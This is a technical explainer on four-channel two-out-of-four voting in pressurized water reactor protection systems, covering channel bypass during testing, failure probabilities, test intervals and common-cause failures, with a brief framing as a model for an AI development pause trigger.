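# Two-out-of-four voting in reactor protection systems, channel bypass during testing, and what an AI pause trigger would need to copy it

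## How a reactor protection system decides to shut down

A reactor protection system automatically shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measured quantity, such as pressure or neutron flux, passes a preset limit. Relays or electronic cards combine signals from sensors, and circuit breakers cut the current to the machinery that holds the control rods out of the core. The rods then enter the core and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction. Engineers call this rapid insertion a reactor trip, or scram. According to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, a plain-language guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, full insertion takes a handful of seconds.

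A reactor protection system can make two kinds of error. In a missed trip, the reactor keeps running after it has passed a real limit. In a spurious trip, it shuts down when nothing is wrong, and the plant loses output for no gain in safety. If the system relied on a single sensor, a sensor stuck at a normal reading would block a needed trip, and one stuck at a high reading would cause a spurious one. Pressurized water reactors, the type described here, therefore usually measure the same quantity through four separate channels, each a complete chain from sensor to yes-or-no output, and trip when any two channels signal that they should. Anyone who wants to fix in advance the measurements that would start a pause in AI development faces the same trade-off between missed and spurious triggers.

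The events that require the system to act are fairly ordinary. *Reactor Protection System*, a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual for plants designed by Combustion Engineering, lists turbine trips, loss of condenser vacuum and loss of offsite power among the events to expect at least once in a plant's life. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* reports that failure of the protection system accounted for only 6.3 percent of the calculated risk of core damage at the Surry plant and 1.3 percent at Sequoyah. But if the system never worked, the risk would be about 1,300 times higher at Surry and 450 times higher at Sequoyah.

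### One signal, from sensor to rods

A reactor protection system shuts down the reactor when, for example, pressurizer pressure gets too high. The pressurizer is a tank on the reactor's coolant loop that keeps the water under enough pressure not to boil. If the turbine trips or the feedwater stops, the steam generators remove less heat, so the coolant warms and expands, and the pressure rises. Shutting down the reactor protects the vessel and piping that contain the coolant.

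*Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) uses a four-loop Westinghouse plant as its model. Four pressure transmitters serve the plant's pressurizer, one for each channel. In each channel, a processing module converts the transmitter's output and passes it to a bistable, an electronic switch that turns the continuously varying signal into an on-off signal at an adjustable setpoint. The setpoint in the NRC manual is 2,385 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, or about 164 bar. The bistable supplies a steady voltage below that pressure and no voltage at or above it.

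The bistable's output keeps one relay energized in each of two separate logic cabinets, train A and train B. When the voltage disappears, both relays drop out, and each opens a contact in its own train's circuit. The reactor keeps running because the contacts form a network that still passes current when one channel has tripped. A second channel has to reach its setpoint before the path breaks.

That current feeds an undervoltage coil, which holds a reactor trip breaker closed. When the current stops, the breaker opens. The same breaker also has a shunt trip coil, which normally carries no current and forces the breaker open when a trip signal energizes it. Either coil can open the breaker on its own. The two breakers, one for each train, stand in series on the line that supplies the rod drives, so opening either one cuts power to all the drives. The 40 to 60 rod assemblies then fall into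 the core under their own weight.

Older plants count tripped channels with relay contacts alone. A four-loop plant of this kind needs roughly 750 relays with 4,000 contacts, in fourteen cabinets. By the late 1990s, about 70 percent of Westinghouse protection systems had solid-state logic, which fits into six cabinets. In these solid-state systems, a circuit card in each train checks whether at least two of the four pressure channels have tripped and sends the result to a driver card that controls the breaker.

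The four channels share as little as possible. Each has its own cable trays, penetrations through the containment wall, equipment rack and power source. The one deliberate exception is that some of the plant's ordinary control systems take their readings from the protection channels, through isolation amplifiers that let a signal out and keep electrical faults from coming back in. Combustion Engineering avoided this link by fitting separate sensors for control and protection.

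### Six pairs in place of two trains

Combustion Engineering used a different circuit for the same voting rule. The four channels form six pairs, and the plant has one logic matrix for each pair (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD). Every bistable drives three relays, one for each matrix that includes its channel. A bistable in channel C, for instance, opens contacts in AC, BC and CD. A matrix's output relays stay energized as long as current can pass through either channel's contacts, and de-energize when both channels' contacts open for the same measured quantity. Any one of the six matrices can trip the reactor.

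Each matrix has four output relays, which open contacts in the circuits of four control relays, K1 to K4. In the most common version, each control relay opens two of eight breakers. The rod drives draw their power through two parallel branches, so breakers must open in both branches before the rods fall. In the *Reliability Study* for Combustion Engineering plants, Wierman, Beck and colleagues (2002) found other arrangements, with four contactors instead of trip breakers at Palisades and Fort Calhoun, and four breakers at Palo Verde.

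An example in the NRC manual for these plants shows that two channels must signal a trip on the same quantity for the protection system to shut down the reactor. A steam generator slowly leaks steam into the containment building. Channel A registers high containment pressure first, at 2.8 pounds per square inch, and channel C then registers low pressure in the steam generator. Both trip signals are correct and result from the same leak, but the reactor keeps running because they concern different quantities. Only when channel D also registers low steam generator pressure does the CD matrix lose its current and release the rods.

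Voting guards against faulty instruments, but each vote covers only one quantity. To guard against a badly chosen quantity, plants rely on diversity, the use of different physical measurements that would each reveal the same problem. High containment pressure and low steam generator pressure, for example, each have their own four channels and their own vote, and either vote alone can shut the reactor down. Eide and colleagues report that at least three such quantities are generally available to start a trip for any upset that requires one in a Westinghouse plant.

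Both layouts are also vulnerable to failures in the few shared devices that carry out the result of the vote. In the Westinghouse plant, every automatic trip has to pass through train A or train B, so if both trains fail, the reactor won't trip automatically no matter how many channels have tripped. In the Combustion Engineering plant, all six matrices act through the same four control relays. Two-out-of-four voting covers only the part of the system from the sensors to the vote, so the equipment after the vote needs its own redundancy.

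Digital systems keep the same structure. *Digital System Reliability Test for the Evaluation of Safety Critical Software*, by Shin, Nam and colleagues, describes a Korean design in which processors replace bistables and relay matrices. Each of its four channels compares the measured value with the setpoint and sends the result to the other three over optical fibre, which keeps the channels electrically isolated. Each channel then takes its own two-out-of-four vote.

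### Why a loss of power drops the rods

All these designs need current to hold the rods out of the core, so the rods drop in when power is lost. If the protection system loses power, the undervoltage coils release the breakers. If the rod drives lose power, the rods fall regardless of what the breakers do. The designs work this way because of how the equipment tends to fail. The Westinghouse manual describes loss of input power as the most likely mode of failure, and US regulations require that such a loss leave the system in a safe or otherwise acceptable state.

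The designers also had to keep a partial loss of power from tripping the reactor, because a plant that tripped at every small electrical fault would be hard to run. A Combustion Engineering plant feeds its protection system from four separate electrical buses. Losing one bus opens half of the trip breakers, but these are all in the same branch of the supply, so the other branch keeps the rods up. The loss also changes how many channels it takes to trip the reactor. If the bus behind channel A fails, the AB, AC and AD matrices each lose one side of their circuit, and a trip signal from B, C or D alone is then enough. The plant keeps running and a real trip is no harder to trigger, but there is less margin against a spurious one.

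This principle does not cover other faults, such as a transmitter that freezes at the normal operating pressure or a breaker that jams shut. Engineers therefore distinguish fail-safe failures, which leave the safety function intact, from non-fail-safe failures, which impair it. A breaker that opens without cause is a fail-safe failure, while one that stays closed after a valid signal to open is a non-fail-safe failure. Eide and colleagues used this division to classify about 15,000 records from Westinghouse plants for the years 1984 to 1995. They needed a third category, "unknown", because some records held too little information to show which type of failure had occurred, so a count of dangerous failures from such records is partly an estimate.

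### The single-failure criterion

This redundancy is there to meet the single-failure criterion, under which no single failure may stop the protection system from doing its job. In the United States, the criterion is part of the General Design Criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a copy of the regulation last checked for updates on August 26, 2026, lists "Single Failure" among the defined terms. The main provisions for protection systems are Criterion 21, on reliability and testability, and Criterion 22, on independence. Criterion 23 covers the safe state after a loss of power.

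The rules around the criterion are changing. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. A narrower rule, the first major change to become final under the same executive order, lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still show that their designs meet NRC requirements (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

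In the Westinghouse plant, if one pressure channel fails, any two of the other three can still trip the reactor. If one logic train fails, the other still has its own breaker. The manual also considers a harder case, in which one faulty instrument both upsets the plant and disables its own channel. This could happen because some control systems use readings from protection channels. The system must still work after a further, independent failure. With four channels, two would remain after both failures, enough to make the vote. With three channels and a two-out-of-three rule, only one would remain, too few to trip the reactor on that signal.

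In the late 1960s, US safety analysts estimated the frequency of upsets in which the reactor fails to trip at less than one in a million per year. They based this on the redundancy in the designs, and left such events out of the accidents that a plant had to withstand. In 1969 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the government's expert panel, objected that one shared cause could disable several channels together, which is now called a common-cause failure. Redundancy protects against any single failure but does not ensure protection against a cause that reaches all four channels. A 1973 regulatory report then estimated the probability of failure at about 7 in 100,000 each time a trip was needed.

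### Signals with other voting rules

Two-out-of-four is the most common rule. Ten of the sixteen entries in the representative list of Westinghouse trip signals in Eide and colleagues' study use it. The other six show how designers fitted the voting rule to the signal.

| Trip signal | Voting rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High neutron flux, source range | 1 of 2 | Stop an unintended power rise before or just after startup |
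| High neutron flux, intermediate range | 1 of 2 | Stop an unintended power rise at low power |
| High pressurizer water level | 2 of 3 | Keep the pressurizer from filling completely with water |
| Low coolant flow | 2 of 3 in any one of four loops | Keep enough flow to cool the core |
| High pressurizer pressure | 2 of 4 | Protect the vessel and piping |
| Turbine trip | 2 of 3 oil-pressure signals, or 4 of 4 stop valves shut | Remove the heat source when the steam load disappears |

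Both one-out-of-two signals are used during startup and at low power. A spurious trip then interrupts little or no electricity production, which probably explains why the designers accepted a rule that lets one faulty sensor trip the reactor. Westinghouse plants with three coolant loops generally have three channels where the four-loop plants have four. By contrast, all nine trip signals that Wierman and colleagues list for Combustion Engineering plants use two-out-of-four voting.

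### What a surveillance test does to a channel

A protection channel may sit idle for months, and a fault that blocks it can stay hidden until the plant needs it. Technicians therefore carry out surveillance tests, scheduled checks that a channel still responds at its setpoint, while the reactor runs. In Westinghouse plants, they compare the readings of the redundant channels every 12 hours to find any sensor that has drifted from the others. Every three months they test the electronics. A switch replaces the sensor's signal with a test signal and routes the bistable's output to a lamp. The technician raises the test signal until the lamp shows that the bistable has flipped, and records the value. This test leaves out the sensor, so technicians calibrate it separately at each refuelling or every 18 months.

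During the electronic test the channel cannot respond to the real pressure, so its vote is held at either "no" (bypassed) or "yes" (tripped). If the channel is bypassed, two of the other three must call for a trip, but if it is tripped, one is enough. In a Combustion Engineering plant, the technician bypasses a channel by turning a key, which closes contacts in parallel with the bistable's so that current can flow whatever the bistable does. In a Westinghouse relay plant, a switch disconnects the bistable from the logic, which affects the vote in the same way as a real trip.

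| State of the channel under test | Calls needed from the other three | If one of the three is dead | If one of the three calls falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | Two | Both remaining channels must work | No trip |
| Tripped | One | Either remaining channel can trip the reactor | Spurious trip |

The system meets the single-failure criterion whether the channel under test is tripped or bypassed, because the remaining channels can still trip the reactor even if one of them fails. If the channel is tripped, one false signal from another channel during the test will shut down the plant. Bypassing it avoids this but gives less protection against a missed trip.

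If one channel is bypassed in a two-out-of-three system, both of the others must work, so a single failed channel can prevent a trip. Technicians therefore have to put the channel under test in the tripped state. The plant then runs on a one-out-of-two vote until the test is over, and a false signal from either remaining channel would shut down the reactor. According to the Combustion Engineering manual, the fourth channel is there so that operators can bypass one for testing or maintenance and still have a full two-out-of-three system.

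Before 1986, technicians at Westinghouse plants tested each channel monthly and kept it tripped during the test. That year Westinghouse obtained NRC approval, based on risk calculations, to test channels quarterly and bypass them during tests instead of tripping them. Some plants could not make full use of the change because their wiring allows a bypass only with temporary jumpers or disconnected leads. Those plants must still trip the channel during testing.

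Downstream of the vote, technicians can test a logic train only in bypass, because tripping it would open its breaker and shut the reactor down. Only the other train remains in service during the test. Before testing a breaker, technicians close a spare, called the bypass breaker, in parallel with the one being tested. The train still in service controls both that spare and its own breaker. An interlock prevents anyone from bypassing both trains at once by opening both bypass breakers if someone tries to close the second while the first is closed.

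## Probability theory: why four channels and two votes

The protection a plant loses by bypassing a channel depends on how often channels fail and how many have to fail together. Let p be the chance that a channel fails to signal a trip when the reactor needs one, and q the chance that it signals a trip when nothing is wrong. Assume for now that the channels fail independently, so a fault in one doesn't make a fault in another more likely. The chance that two particular channels both fail to signal is then p², and for three it is p³. Since p and q are small, each additional channel that has to fail makes a joint failure far less likely.

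### Counting the ways a vote can fail

Under a two-out-of-three rule, the system misses a trip when at least two of the three channels fail to signal. There are three possible pairs (AB, AC and BC), and each pair fails with probability p², so the probability of a missed trip is about 3p². This sum counts the failure of all three channels three times, and the exact figure is 3p² − 2p³. If p is below 1 in 100, the difference is under one percent, so 3p² is accurate enough. A spurious trip needs two false signals at once, so by the same reasoning its probability is about 3q².

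With a fourth channel and the same two-vote requirement, the system misses a trip only if at least three channels fail to vote. There are four ways to pick the three, so the chance is about 4p³, much lower than with three channels. Two false votes still cause a spurious trip, and four channels form six pairs, so that chance is about 6q², twice what it is with three channels.

Every M-out-of-N rule misses a trip when N − M + 1 channels fail to signal, and trips spuriously when M channels signal falsely. The leading coefficient in each probability formula is the number of ways to choose those channels. *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (Vaurio and Sciaudone, Argonne National Laboratory, 1979) lists the exact formulas for a missed response under every such rule with up to four channels, including 4p³ − 3p⁴ for two-out-of-four.

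| Voting rule | Missed trip | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | p² | 2q |
| Two-out-of-two | 2p | q² |
| Two-out-of-three | 3p² | 3q² |
| One-out-of-two taken twice | 2p² | 4q² |
| Two-out-of-four | 4p³ | 6q² |
| Three-out-of-four | 6p² | 4q³ |

The exponent is the number of faults it takes to produce the error, and for any M-out-of-N rule the two exponents add up to N + 1. With two channels they add up to three, so one error always needs only a single fault. Three channels are the fewest that can require two faults for each error. A fourth channel adds one more fault to the total, and the number of votes required determines which error becomes harder to produce.

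Many boiling water reactors, in which the coolant boils in the core and drives the turbine directly, use four channels in a one-out-of-two taken twice arrangement. The channels form two pairs, and the reactor trips when at least one channel in each pair signals a trip. The system misses a trip if both channels of either pair fail to signal, which gives 2p². A spurious trip needs one false signal from each pair, which can happen in four combinations, giving 4q². Two-out-of-four also trips on two signals from the same pair, so it has somewhat more spurious trips and far fewer missed ones.

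Babcock & Wilcox, a third US maker of pressurized water reactors, used both rules in one system. *Justification for Increasing the Reactor Trip System On-Line Test Intervals* (Enzinna, Levinson and Swanson, 1989) explains that the channels vote two-out-of-four and the trip breakers downstream use one-out-of-two taken twice. The design also combines votes on different quantities, so two channels can trip the reactor even if each is responding to a different quantity, which was not possible in the Combustion Engineering design.

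Pooling makes spurious trips more likely and missed trips less likely. Suppose each channel monitors nine quantities, each with its own chance q of a false call. With nine separate votes, the chance of a spurious trip is 9 × 6q², or 54q². If calls on different quantities can combine, each channel has a chance of about 9q of making a false call, and the chance of a spurious trip rises to 6 × (9q)², or 486q². If an event moves two of the quantities, separate votes miss it with probability (4p³)², or 16p⁶. With pooling, a channel misses the event only if both of its instruments fail, so the chance of a missed trip falls to 4p⁶. Both figures are so small that the gain would hardly matter if the instruments failed independently.

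### The case for a fourth channel

Three channels would be enough if they never had to leave service. According to the NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation* (2001), which explains the standard operating rules for Combustion Engineering plants, three of the four channels meet Criterion 21's requirements for redundancy and testability.

The fourth channel matters during a test. In a plant with only three channels, bypassing the one under test raises the chance of a missed trip to 2p, and tripping it raises the chance of a spurious trip to 2q. No voting rule for the remaining two channels can require two faults for both errors. In a plant with four channels, bypassing one leaves a 3p² chance of a missed trip and a 3q² chance of a spurious trip, so each error still takes two faults.

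This argument does not favour two votes over three. A three-out-of-four system would do just as well during a test if technicians tripped the channel instead of bypassing it, since a reactor trip would then need only two votes from the other three channels. With all four channels in service, a two-out-of-four system misses a needed trip only if three channels fail to vote for it, but two false votes are enough to cause an unneeded one. In a three-out-of-four system, two failures are enough to miss a trip, and it takes three false votes to cause one. A designer who fears a missed trip more than a lost day of output will choose two votes.

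A channel that will fail to trip when needed is also harder to notice than one that trips falsely. In the Combustion Engineering design, a tripped channel sets off an indication at its cabinet and an alarm elsewhere, so operators can deal with it before a second channel trips. A channel that will fail to trip may look normal until someone tests it. With one such channel, a three-out-of-four system would need all three of the others to trip, and one more fault of the same kind would disable it. A two-out-of-four system would still work as two-out-of-three.

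### Five states of a four-channel system

The formulas give the protection available in each state of a four-channel system. The example uses p = 0.00075 and q = 0.001, both chosen for illustration.

| State | Calls needed from the channels in service | Missed trip | Spurious trip | Missed trip in the example | Spurious trip in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in service | 2 of 4 | 4p³ | 6q² | 1.7 in a billion | 6 in a million |
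| One bypassed | 2 of 3 | 3p² | 3q² | 1.7 in a million | 3 in a million |
| One tripped | 1 of 3 | p³ | 3q | 0.4 in a billion | 3 in a thousand |
| One bypassed, one tripped | 1 of 2 | p² | 2q | 0.6 in a million | 2 in a thousand |
| Two bypassed | 2 of 2 | 2p | q² | 1.5 in a thousand | 1 in a million |

Bypassing one channel raises the chance of a missed trip a thousandfold. It also halves the chance of a spurious trip, because the number of channel pairs that could cause one falls from six to three. Tripping the channel instead cuts the chance of a missed trip to a quarter and raises the chance of a spurious one five hundredfold. The thousandfold increase is 3/(4p) and the five hundredfold increase is 1/(2q), so both grow as the channels become more reliable. The thousandfold increase is so large partly because the chance of a missed trip was very small to begin with.

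The chance of a missed trip with two channels bypassed is 2p, twice that of a single channel working alone. Interlocks in Combustion Engineering plants therefore prevent anyone from bypassing the same quantity in two channels at once. The NRC also warns that a plant can reach the same condition by accident if one channel is bypassed and another has failed. Its remedy is to trip the second channel, which moves the system to the fourth row of the table, where either of the two healthy channels can shut the reactor down.

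The standard rules set deadlines for moving a plant between these states. When operators find one channel inoperable, they have an hour to bypass or trip it. The NRC prefers bypass because it protects better against spurious trips. Within 48 hours, they must return the channel to service or trip it. With two channels inoperable, they must bypass one and trip the other within an hour, then restore one within 48 hours.

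Tests are short, so the average effect is much smaller than the thousandfold jump. Suppose technicians test each of the four channels once a quarter and each test takes two hours. A channel is then under test for 8 of about 2,190 hours, or 0.37 percent of the time. If technicians bypass the channel during the test, the average chance of a missed trip rises from 1.7 to about 8 in a billion, with most of that total coming from the eight hours of testing. If they trip the channel instead, the average chance of a missed trip hardly changes, but the average chance of a spurious trip rises from 6 to about 17 in a million. On these figures, bypassing the channel adds about six missed trips for every billion times the reactor needs one, and avoids a nearly threefold increase in spurious trips.

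### Faults that stay hidden until a test

The value of p rises between tests, because a channel is known to work just after a test and may then develop a hidden fault. If hidden faults occur at a constant rate r, the chance that a channel has one at time s after its last test is about rs, which averages rT/2 over a test interval T.

For a two-out-of-three system whose channels are all tested at the same time, the chance of a missed trip at time s is 3(rs)², which averages to (rT)² over the interval. For a two-out-of-four system, the chance is 4(rs)³, which averages to (rT)³. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) gives a general formula for M-out-of-N systems that reduces to the same two averages when failures are independent and repair time is negligible.

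Brissaud and Oliveira also warn against averaging each channel's failure probability before combining them. Putting p = rT/2 into 4p³ gives only half the correct average of (rT)³, and putting it into 3p² gives three quarters of the correct (rT)². The shortcut fails because the channels' failure probabilities rise together between tests. In a two-out-of-four system, about 68 percent of the missed-trip risk falls in the last quarter of the interval, when all four channels have gone longest without a test. In the example, the average for one channel is p = 0.00075, so rT is 0.0015. The true figure for simultaneous testing is therefore 3.4 in a billion instead of 1.7.

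Plants can recover this loss by spreading the tests out. Vaurio and Sciaudone compared three schedules. If the channels' test times are unrelated, the simple product is correct, and the figure for a two-out-of-four system is ½(rT)³. If technicians space the four channels' tests equally through the interval, the figure drops to ⅜(rT)³, because at any moment at least one channel has had a recent test. Staggering helps a two-out-of-three system less, reducing its figure from (rT)² to ⅔(rT)².

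The exponents also determine how much a longer test interval raises unavailability. Moving from monthly to quarterly tests, as Westinghouse plants did after 1986, triples T. This multiplies the average unavailability from hidden faults by 3 for a single channel, by 9 for two-out-of-three and by 27 for two-out-of-four. If the failures are independent, however, the two-out-of-four figure is still a few in a billion.

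This model treats a channel as either working or dead, but the faults technicians find are usually less severe. According to the NRC, channels most often become inoperable through outright failure or through drift in the bistable or its processing module. The drift is typically small and delays the trip slightly.

The model also overstates reliability because it assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. In their worked cases, Brissaud and Oliveira assumed that periodic tests would find 90 or 70 percent of the faults that continuous diagnostics miss. The rest remain until a real demand reveals them. In the example, r is about one hidden fault per channel every 167 years. If tests could not detect a tenth of these faults, and the channel went eight years without a demand or an overhaul, that tenth would add an average unavailability of 0.0024. This is about three times the 0.00075 assumed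 for all hidden faults together, and more frequent testing would not reduce it.

### Why testing too often also has a cost

Shorter intervals leave less time for hidden faults to build up, but each test may take the channel out of service. If a test of length t disables the channel throughout, a single channel is unavailable for a fraction t/T of the time because of testing. Adding the hidden faults gives an average unavailability of

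U = t/T + rT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. U is smallest where the two are equal, at T = √(2t/r). If tests took no time, the best interval would be zero, meaning continuous testing. Vaurio and Sciaudone derive a fuller version that includes repair time and several kinds of human error, and it reduces to this one when those are absent.

With the hidden-fault rate from the example and a two-hour test, the best interval is about 2,400 hours, or 101 days.

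| Test interval | Unavailable because of tests | Unavailable because of hidden faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.0119 | 0.0001 | 0.0120 |
| One month | 0.0027 | 0.0003 | 0.0030 |
| Three months | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| One year | 0.0002 | 0.0030 | 0.0032 |

A channel tested every week would be unavailable about seven times as often as one tested every three months. Unavailability changes little near the best interval, so a plant does not need to know r precisely. The best interval is close to the quarterly one that plants use partly because the calculation assumes a two-hour test. A half-hour test would halve the best interval, to about 50 days.

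The result does not carry over directly to a voting system, because the other channels can still trip the reactor while one is under test. With one of four channels bypassed, the chance of a missed trip is 3p², and p shrinks when tests are more frequent. The extra risk from bypass, averaged over time, is (4t/T) × 3(rT/2)², or 3r²tT, which falls as the interval gets shorter. If downtime and hidden faults were the only considerations, a two-out-of-four plant would therefore gain from testing more often, at least until the tests began to overlap.

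Mistakes during testing bring the tradeoff back. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) list several ways a test can leave equipment worse than before. It may break a component at once or introduce a defect that causes a failure later. Technicians may also disconnect, reconnect or test the wrong component. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval*, a paper from the University of Denver, models the best interval when an inspector may overlook a failed system or leave a good one disabled.

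The two mistakes affect the choice of interval differently. If inspectors overlook a fraction f of faults, some faults last for two or more intervals and the hidden-fault term grows by a factor of (1 + f)/(1 − f), which favours somewhat shorter intervals. If each test has a chance a of leaving the channel disabled until the next test, the channel's unavailability rises by about a, whatever the interval. Vaurio and Sciaudone put the chance of such test-related failures at around 1 in 1,000, more than the example's allowance of 0.00075 for all hidden faults.

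An unavailability of that size, which testing cannot remove, changes the result for the voting system. The risk during each hour of bypass is now roughly the same however recently the other channels passed their tests, so testing more often increases the total risk from bypass. With a = 0.001, two-hour tests and the hidden-fault rate from the example, a two-out-of-four system is least likely to miss a trip when the test interval is about two months.

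### A vote that changes as sensors leave service

A protection system can change its voting rule when a second channel is bypassed, instead of forbidding the second bypass. *Power supply with nuclear reactor*, a US patent filed in 1981 and granted in 1984, describes logic that requires two calls as long as more than two sensors for a quantity remain in service. Once two or fewer remain, the logic requires one call fewer than the number of sensors left. Two-out-of-four therefore becomes two-out-of-three after one bypass and one-out-of-two after a second. A third bypass leaves only one sensor, so the number of calls required falls to zero and the reactor trips.

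Each of the four channels in the patent controls its own pair of breaker contactors, and the rods fall when any two pairs open. The channels exchange their sensor readings and bypass status over optical fibres. If a technician bypasses the pressurizer pressure sensor in channel 1, the logic blocks the trip signal to channel 1's contactors. If someone then bypasses the same sensor in channel 2, the logic there detects the existing bypass and opens channel 2's contactors. The reactor keeps running, but a trip signal from channel 3 or channel 4 will now open a second pair and shut down the reactor.

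The second bypass thus leaves one channel bypassed and one tripped. With the example's numbers, the chance of a missed trip is then 0.6 in a million, compared with 1.5 in a thousand if both channels were truly bypassed. The chance of a spurious trip is 2 in a thousand, compared with 1 in a million for two true bypasses. Operators who follow the NRC's rules for two failed channels put the system in the same state by hand.

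To count the calls, the logic in each channel treats its own sensor separately from the other three. For channel 1, A is a call from the local sensor, and B, C and D are calls from the others. The channel opens its contactors if A and at least one of B, C and D are present, or if at least two of B, C and D are present. These conditions cover all six pairs. In the simplest version, one processor evaluates both conditions, and if it fails, that channel may not respond. The other three channels have their own processors, and two channels are enough to trip the reactor. A more reliable version divides the two conditions between two processors.

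The inventors set a goal of at most 3.4 failures to trip in every 10 million demands. This is about 200 times the example's probability that four independent channels miss a trip, which leaves ample room for computer failures. They expected a processor's circuit cards to last less than 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and concluded that periodic tests alone would not meet the goal. They added a circuit that sends the computer an alternating signal and sounds an alarm if the correct reply does not come back within about 20 milliseconds. For faults that this check can detect, T in the formulas is almost zero. In their reliability study, the inventors assumed that continuous tests would find 90 percent of failures in the bypass unit but only 50 percent of those in the data links.

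### When channels share a part

All these figures depend on the channels failing independently. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, 2020) analyses a gas-fired boiler in which a single shared part can defeat the vote. Three sensors measure the water level in the boiler's drum, and the boiler trips if two of the three read too low. Because water's density changes with pressure, the software corrects all three readings with the output of one pressure sensor. It switches to a second pressure sensor only if it detects a fault in the first.

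An undetected error in that pressure sensor can therefore make all three level readings too high at once. Jahanian and colleagues put the chance that any given two level sensors both read high at 1.9 in 10 million. The three possible pairs add up to about 6 in 10 million, which is the 3p² of a two-out-of-three vote. The chance of an undetected high reading from the pressure sensor is about 4.4 in 10,000, more than 700 times as large. Their total for the sensors, 1.3 in 1,000, overstates the risk because it counts the same pressure fault three times. Even with that fault counted only once, the three-channel vote is no more reliable than a single sensor.

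Brissaud and Oliveira account for shared causes with a separate term in the formula. If a fraction β of hidden faults affects all channels together, the extra unavailability is about βrT/2, which is proportional to rT however many channels there are. With β = 0.05, one of the values in their worked cases, the unavailability in the example is 38 in a million from shared faults and 3.4 in a billion from independent ones. Adding a fifth channel would reduce only the unavailability from independent faults.

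A term of this kind also reduces the calculated effect of bypassing a channel, because a fault that disables every channel blocks the trip whether three or four are in service. When Enzinna and colleagues included shared causes and breaker failures in a model of two Babcock & Wilcox designs, bypassing a channel raised the chance of a missed trip about threefold in one and made no visible difference in the other. The thousandfold increase in the example therefore holds for perfectly independent channels. Under NRC rules, plants normally have 48 hours to restore or trip a bypassed channel, but the agency's staff may allow longer where a plant has shown that its channels are sufficiently independent.

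## Risk calculations that justified testing in bypass

In February 1983 the Westinghouse Owners Group, an association of utilities with Westinghouse reactors, asked the NRC for permission to test protection channels less often and to bypass them during the tests. It supported the request with a probabilistic risk assessment. Such an assessment combines the frequency of upsets with the chance that safety equipment fails to deal with them to estimate the expected number of core melts per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Missed trips and spurious trips can both lead to a core melt, so the calculation measures both errors on the same scale.

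### The change of 1985

In WCAP-10271, the group proposed four changes, according to *Issue 112*, the NRC's summary of the case. Technicians would test each channel every three months instead of every month, and would bypass the channel while testing it instead of tripping it. A failed channel could stay untripped for six hours instead of one. If technicians then had to test another channel measuring the same quantity, they would have four hours instead of two, with the failed channel tripped and the one under test bypassed.

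| Effect of the four changes | Estimate in WCAP-10271 |
|---|---|
| Chance of a missed trip | Up 4 in 10 million per demand |
| Core melts after missed trips | Up 5 per 100 million reactor-years |
| Core melts after spurious trips | Down 7 per 100 million reactor-years |
| Net change in core melts | Down 2 per 100 million reactor-years |

The net figure is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the increase from missed trips were 40 percent larger, the gain would disappear. The gain is also tiny compared with the plant's total risk. *RPS and ESFAS Test Times and Completion Times (WCAP-14333)* (2002), a proposal from the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), gives the total before the changes as about 5,700 core-damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years, so a fall of 2 is about 0.04 percent.

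The NRC concluded that the risk would stay essentially the same and costs would fall. The owners had estimated that testing the channels took 3,120 working hours per reactor each year. Cutting the number of tests by two thirds would save about one person's annual work at each plant, or $160 million at 61 reactors over an average of 26 years. The NRC accepted WCAP-10271 in February 1985, with some limitations, and plants began to change their practice the following year.

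### Why a spurious trip carries risk

A trip stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay and give off heat. Pumps and valves have to keep cooling the core while pressures and flows change throughout the plant. They nearly always succeed, but each trip carries some risk that a feedwater pump will fail or a relief valve will stick open, and a spurious trip adds that risk for no benefit.

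In their 1989 analysis of Babcock & Wilcox plants, Enzinna and colleagues took the chance of a core melt after a spurious trip to be 3.7 in 10 million, based on a risk assessment of the Oconee plant in South Carolina. For missed trips, they assumed that a plant whose protection system never worked would have 0.2 core melts a year. The Westinghouse estimates imply a similar figure of 0.125 a year (5 × 10⁻⁸ divided by 4 × 10⁻⁷).

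One extra spurious trip a year adds as much risk as raising the chance of a missed trip by about 1.9 in a million (3.7 × 10⁻⁷ divided by 0.2). If the chance of a missed trip is already far below that, making the system trip more readily can remove only a little risk, and the extra spurious trips can easily add more than that.

### A failed channel that technicians cannot reach

Babcock & Wilcox owners used this reasoning in a dispute with the NRC over failed channels. In 1986 they had asked to test instrument channels every six months instead of every month. The NRC agreed in December 1988, on condition that operators trip any failed channel they could not repair within 48 hours. The owners wanted to keep such a channel bypassed until it was repaired, as the licences of several plants already allowed. The B&W Owners Group (1989) wrote to the NRC that no plant would adopt the longer test interval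 until the agency had ruled on the appeal.

Most repairs take less than 48 hours, but some sensors are attached to the pressurized coolant system, and technicians can replace them only when the reactor is shut down. In a survey, the owners reported several failed temperature sensors at Oconee that had to wait for refuelling, and four failures at Arkansas Nuclear One between 1980 and 1985 that required staff to enter the reactor building. A 48-hour limit could therefore leave a plant with one channel tripped for months.

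Enzinna and colleagues compared the two options at Oconee and at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, assuming that one channel had failed and could not be repaired while the reactor ran.

| | All four in service | One bypassed | One tripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a missed trip, Davis-Besse | 9 in a billion | 30 in a billion | 9 in a billion |
| Chance of a missed trip, Oconee | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
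| Spurious trips per year, either plant | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Core melts per 100 million reactor-years, Davis-Besse | 11 | 11 | 27 |
| Core melts per 100 million reactor-years, Oconee | 31 | 31 | 47 |

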